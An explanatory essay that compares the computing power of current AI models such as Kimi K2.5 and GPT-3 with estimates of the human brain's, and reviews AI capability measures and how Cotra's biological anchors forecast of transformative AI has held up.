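Current AI systems do much of the work that people had in mind when they estimated the brain's computing power, and it is far easier to count a machine's operations than a brain's. The best-known systems are language models, neural networks that produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and each one takes a pass through the network. In a simple network, as Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, explains, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per pass. This gives the usual rule:

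running compute in FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

The active parameters are the ones the network uses for a given token. Many recent models consist of a large number of smaller networks and send each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2.5, whose parameters the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. At 50 tokens a second it needs:

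2 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 50 = 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is a third of the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain (10^13 FLOP/s), about 1/300 of his central figure (10^15) and about 1/30,000 of the high end (10^17).

Fifty tokens a second is also much faster than people speak or read, which Cotra puts at averages of 2.5 and 4 words a second. At five tokens a second, roughly reading speed, the model would need only 3.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s. It would still need memory for all trillion parameters, because any of them might be active for the next token.

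Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their strongest models, so we can only work out how much compute different sizes would imply. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical models.

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 32 billion | 6.4 × 10^10 | 3.2 × 10^12 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 3.5 × 10^11 | 1.8 × 10^13 |
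| Closed model, if it has 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^12 | 10^14 |
| Closed model, if it has 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 2 × 10^13 | 10^15 |

A closed model would need ten trillion active parameters to reach 10^15 FLOP/s at this speed, over 300 times as many as Kimi K2.5 has.

Byrnes compared GPT-3 directly with the brain in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He supposed that a tenth of the cortex does the kind of work GPT-3 does, and that one thought takes 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, a thought takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He put one pass through GPT-3, plus the backward pass that a network uses for learning, at 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much. By the rule above, the two passes together take about 10^12 FLOP, which is a third as much as a thought. It is also far from clear that producing one token corresponds to having one thought.

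### Long inputs, long reasoning and many agents

The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each new token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, although the number of parameters stays the same. Take a network with 60 layers that compares 8,000 numbers for each earlier token in every layer. Scoring the earlier token takes a multiplication and an addition for each number, and mixing in its content takes the same again. With 100,000 earlier tokens, about the length of a novel, each new token needs an extra:

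60 × 8,000 × 4 × 100,000 = 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP

This is three times what the rule gives for Kimi K2.5. A model of that size with this kind of attention would need about 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second, just inside Carlsmith's range. With only 1,000 earlier tokens, attention would add about 3%. Developers can also reduce the compute needed, for example by applying attention to only some of the earlier text.

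Many models write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. This multiplies the number of operations per answer but, apart from attention, doesn't change the number per second. For Kimi K2.5, a 500-token answer takes 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP by the rule, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning beforehand would take another 3.2 × 10^15.

A fair comparison with a person therefore has to cover the whole task. A person whose brain does 10^15 FLOP/s uses 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP in 12 hours of work. If an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) could do the same job by writing a million tokens, each with 100,000 earlier tokens as context, an agent the size of Kimi K2.5 would use 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP and finish in under six hours. The person would use about 170 times as much compute as the agent, or less than twice as much if the brain does only 10^13 FLOP/s.

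Companies also run many agents at once, and together these can use more computation than the person. If the job took a hundred of these agents, they would use 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about 60% of the person's total at 10^15 FLOP/s, but 60 times the total at 10^13. The million tokens are an assumption, and a real job could take orders of magnitude more or fewer. So a model can run on far less computing power than a brain and still use more computation for a particular piece of work.

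### What the systems can do

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contains few tasks that long. But Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours.

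In January 2026 Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within weeks she thought that was much too low and expected more than 100 hours. AI agents do even better when a program can check the result. They have written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), projects that would take a person weeks or months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, the horizon for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check would be years to decades.

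Long tasks may be less difficult than their length suggests. Cotra points out that an hour of debugging can't be usefully split up, because each action depends on the one before, whereas a project of several months usually has parts that different people can work on at the same time. Its serial depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence, therefore grows more slowly than its total work. Agents that can do 80-hour tasks might thus manage much larger projects as a team, though she doubts this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well could take two months.

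AI has also solved famous problems in mathematics. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) describes AI solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice under given limits. OpenAI released those solutions in November.

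Progress at paid remote work has been fast too. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

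Even the best of these systems therefore produced worse work than the professional on more than half of the projects. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes AI's continuing struggle to run a business in its main evidence. In early 2026, Cotra still considered AI worse than human researchers at judging which research to pursue and at being creative. So these systems still fall short of AGI, although they do some intellectual work better than nearly anyone.

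Most of these results come from closed models, so we can't tell how many FLOP/s they used. The best models with published parameters are some months behind. When one of them reaches an ability that a closed model showed earlier, anyone can count the operations it uses, which proves that this much running compute is enough for that ability.

An AI system may use far more compute to run than its abilities require. GPT-3, for example, uses over five times as many operations per token as Kimi K2.5 but is far less capable. An AI system's operation count also can't be used to work out how much the brain computes, because while a programmer writes code, the brain also processes vision, maintains balance and forms new memories.

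### Training compute and a human lifetime

A language model has usually finished learning before anyone uses it, while a person spends about twenty years growing up. At Carlsmith's central figure, a brain does the following amount of computation in that time:

10^15 FLOP/s × 20 years × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Training a language model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, or 6 FLOP for each active parameter. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens, counting the earlier model on which it built:

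6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This leaves out later training by trial and error. The next table compares the compute used in some training runs with the compute a brain would use over a twenty-year upbringing, under three estimates of the brain's computing power. The first three rows are based on published model sizes and amounts of training data. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, a closed model from xAI.

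| Model | Training FLOP | Upbringings at 10^13 FLOP/s | At 10^15 | At 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6,000 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 6 × 10^24 | 900 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Grok 4 (2025, estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 80,000 | 800 | 8 |

The largest training runs of 2026 are probably bigger than Grok 4's, but companies rarely publish figures for them. Unless the brain's computing power is near or above the top of Carlsmith's range, the largest training runs already use more computation than a person's brain does while the person grows up. By contrast, running Kimi K2.5 at 50 tokens a second with a short input takes less computation per second than even the lowest brain figure.

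The models also need much more experience than people do. Cotra calculates that a person would take about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. Reading Kimi K2.5's training tokens at the same rate would take 10,000 lifetimes. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s and a person reads three tokens a second, the brain uses about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per token, roughly 1,700 times as much as Kimi K2.5 uses per token in training. This extra computation may be part of the reason people can learn from less text. Children also learn much of what they know from sources other than text.

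AI systems use far more computation for learning, relative to working, than people do. A brain computes at about the same rate throughout life, so Byrnes reasons that raising an engineer to age 20 takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky that training takes several hundred million times as much computation as running the finished system for a year.

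Based on published figures, one copy of Kimi K2.5 that writes 50 tokens a second for a year uses 10^20 FLOP, and training the model took about 60,000 times as much. That ratio is 3,000 times the human ratio but thousands of times smaller than Karnofsky's.

One explanation for the difference is that people don't live long enough to make full use of their brains. According to the usual rules for training language models, a network with as many adjustable connections as the brain should be trained for millions of years. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it explains most of the difference. He suspects that the brain holds less information than the argument assumes and that its learning follows different rules. If he is right that AGI could learn as the brain does and run on a gaming PC, people could also train one on ordinary hardware.

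### Cannell's ranking

In 2022 Cannell proposed that a system's capability depends largely on how much computation it performs while learning. He ranked animals, parts of brains and AI systems on this measure, and some of them are listed below.

| System | Kind | Operations during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Animal | 10^11 |
| Honeybee | Animal | 10^17 |
| AlexNet | Image classifier | 5 × 10^17 |
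| Lizard | Animal | 10^19 |
| AlphaGo | Go program | 5 × 10^20 |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | Part of a brain | 10^21 |
| CLIP | General vision model | 10^21 |
| Cat | Animal | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | Animal | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT | Minecraft player | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | Language model | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human language areas | Part of a brain | 10^24 |
| Human | Animal | 10^25 |

The order is plausible within each group. The animals are ranked from worm to human, and CLIP ranks well above AlexNet, a far less flexible vision system. Comparisons between machines and animals are harder to judge, such as whether a program that plays only Minecraft belongs above a raven. Cannell admits that such comparisons are vague because the machines and the animals do different things.

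How the machines rank against the animals also depends on how he counts. For most of the animals, he multiplies the number of synapses by 100 operations a second and by the time the animal takes to mature. If we count only the spikes that actually arrive, the figure for every brain in the table drops at least a hundredfold. The raven falls below AlphaGo, and the human falls to 10^23, below GPT-3. The order of the animals barely changes, but GPT-3 would rank as the most capable system in the table, which it plainly was not.

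Cannell used this ranking and the growth of training runs to predict that AI would match people between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. Llama 3.1 passed his figure for the human brain in 2024 without matching people in every ability. This is consistent with his view, because he treats computation as a limit on ability and thinks AGI may also need new algorithms. But it means we can't tell from a system's place in the table whether it is an AGI.

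### The biological anchors forecast

Cotra's report of 2020 turned brain figures into a date. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, which she associates with a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Her main method has four steps:

1. Start from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, and assume that a machine needs ten times as much because its design is less efficient. This gives 10^16.
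2. Divide by about 30, based on how existing networks use their parameters. This gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the brain's synapses.
3. Use the trend in existing networks to estimate how many training examples a network of that size needs.
4. Multiply the number of examples by their length and by the running compute.

Cotra was least certain about the effective horizon, her term for the length of an example. A model that predicts the next word can be scored immediately, but one learning to manage a research project might have to work for months before anyone could judge the result. She therefore considered three horizons and added other hypotheses based on a human lifetime, the genome and evolution.

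| Hypothesis | How it sets the training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain does in 32 years, times 1,000: about 10^27 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-based network, examples of seconds or minutes: about 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 750 million | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-based network, examples of hours or days | 30% |
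| Long horizon | Brain-based network, examples of months or years: about 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have done since the first neurons: about 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | 10% |

Tiny worms account for most of the evolution figure. About 10^21 of them are alive at any time, and at 10,000 FLOP/s each, they perform 10^25 FLOP/s in total. About 10^16 seconds have passed since the first neurons evolved, which gives 10^41 FLOP.

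These totals assume the methods of 2020. To estimate a date, Cotra also forecast how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it and how quickly better methods would reduce the amount needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. More aggressive assumptions moved the median to 2040 and more conservative ones moved it to 2090, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

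Six years later, the median of 2052 looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) says the report correctly predicted that larger training runs would keep producing better AI, and was roughly right about spending and the price of computing. It traces most of the error to the forecast of how quickly training methods would improve. Cotra expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the real gain was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, and wrote at the time that she had put less work into this part than any other. Hardware use also grew faster than forecast, so effective compute (computing adjusted for better methods) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

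Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, six years of growth gives about 7 × 10^26 FLOP at 3.6-fold a year and about 5 × 10^29 at 10.7-fold. By this rough estimate, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to more computing than the lifetime hypothesis required and about a twentieth of what the short-horizon hypothesis required. World economic growth is nowhere near 30%, so the lifetime figure was probably too low for transformative AI as Cotra meant it, but it doesn't look as implausible as her 5% weight suggests. She thought it unlikely partly because, if so little computing were enough, a company would already have spent the money.

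In 2022, Cotra moved her own median date for transformative AI to 2040, partly because she had come to think AI could be transformative before it did all kinds of science, if it automated enough of AI research to make that research much faster. She had also underestimated, by nearly a factor of ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. In her 2026 essay, she gives a 10% chance that AI will do all AI research without human help by the end of that year, and thinks this much more likely within three to five years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of its forecasters also brought forward his median date for a narrower goal, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The goal is an AI that a leading company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep, if it had to choose between them.

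The brain figure contributed little to the error. According to Astral Codex Ten, dropping every hypothesis except a brain-based network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. Cotra notes that a network that takes ten times as much compute to run needs about a hundred times as much to train, because a larger network also needs more examples. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will grow a hundredfold in about two years, so a tenfold mistake about the brain would shift the forecast date by only about two years.

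Yudkowsky thought estimates of the brain's computing power barely help predict when AGI will arrive, because researchers would probably discover a new approach that made the calculation irrelevant. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imaginary argument with Moravec, who in Yudkowsky's telling used such an estimate in 1988 to predict strong AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late.

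Yudkowsky has been right about the dates so far, but not for the reason he emphasised. According to Astral Codex Ten, the new approach he emphasised had not appeared by early 2026, and the existing one had improved faster than Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten also credits him with a broader argument that AGI would come before the 2050s, either because existing methods succeeded early or because people had time to invent better ones. Cotra's calculation is easier to defend as a limit on how long AGI could take than as a prediction of the year. If the methods of 2020 would be enough by 2052, a better method could only bring the date forward. But that defence depends on her estimate of how much computation those methods need, and she left a 10% chance that even as much computation as all of evolution would not be enough.
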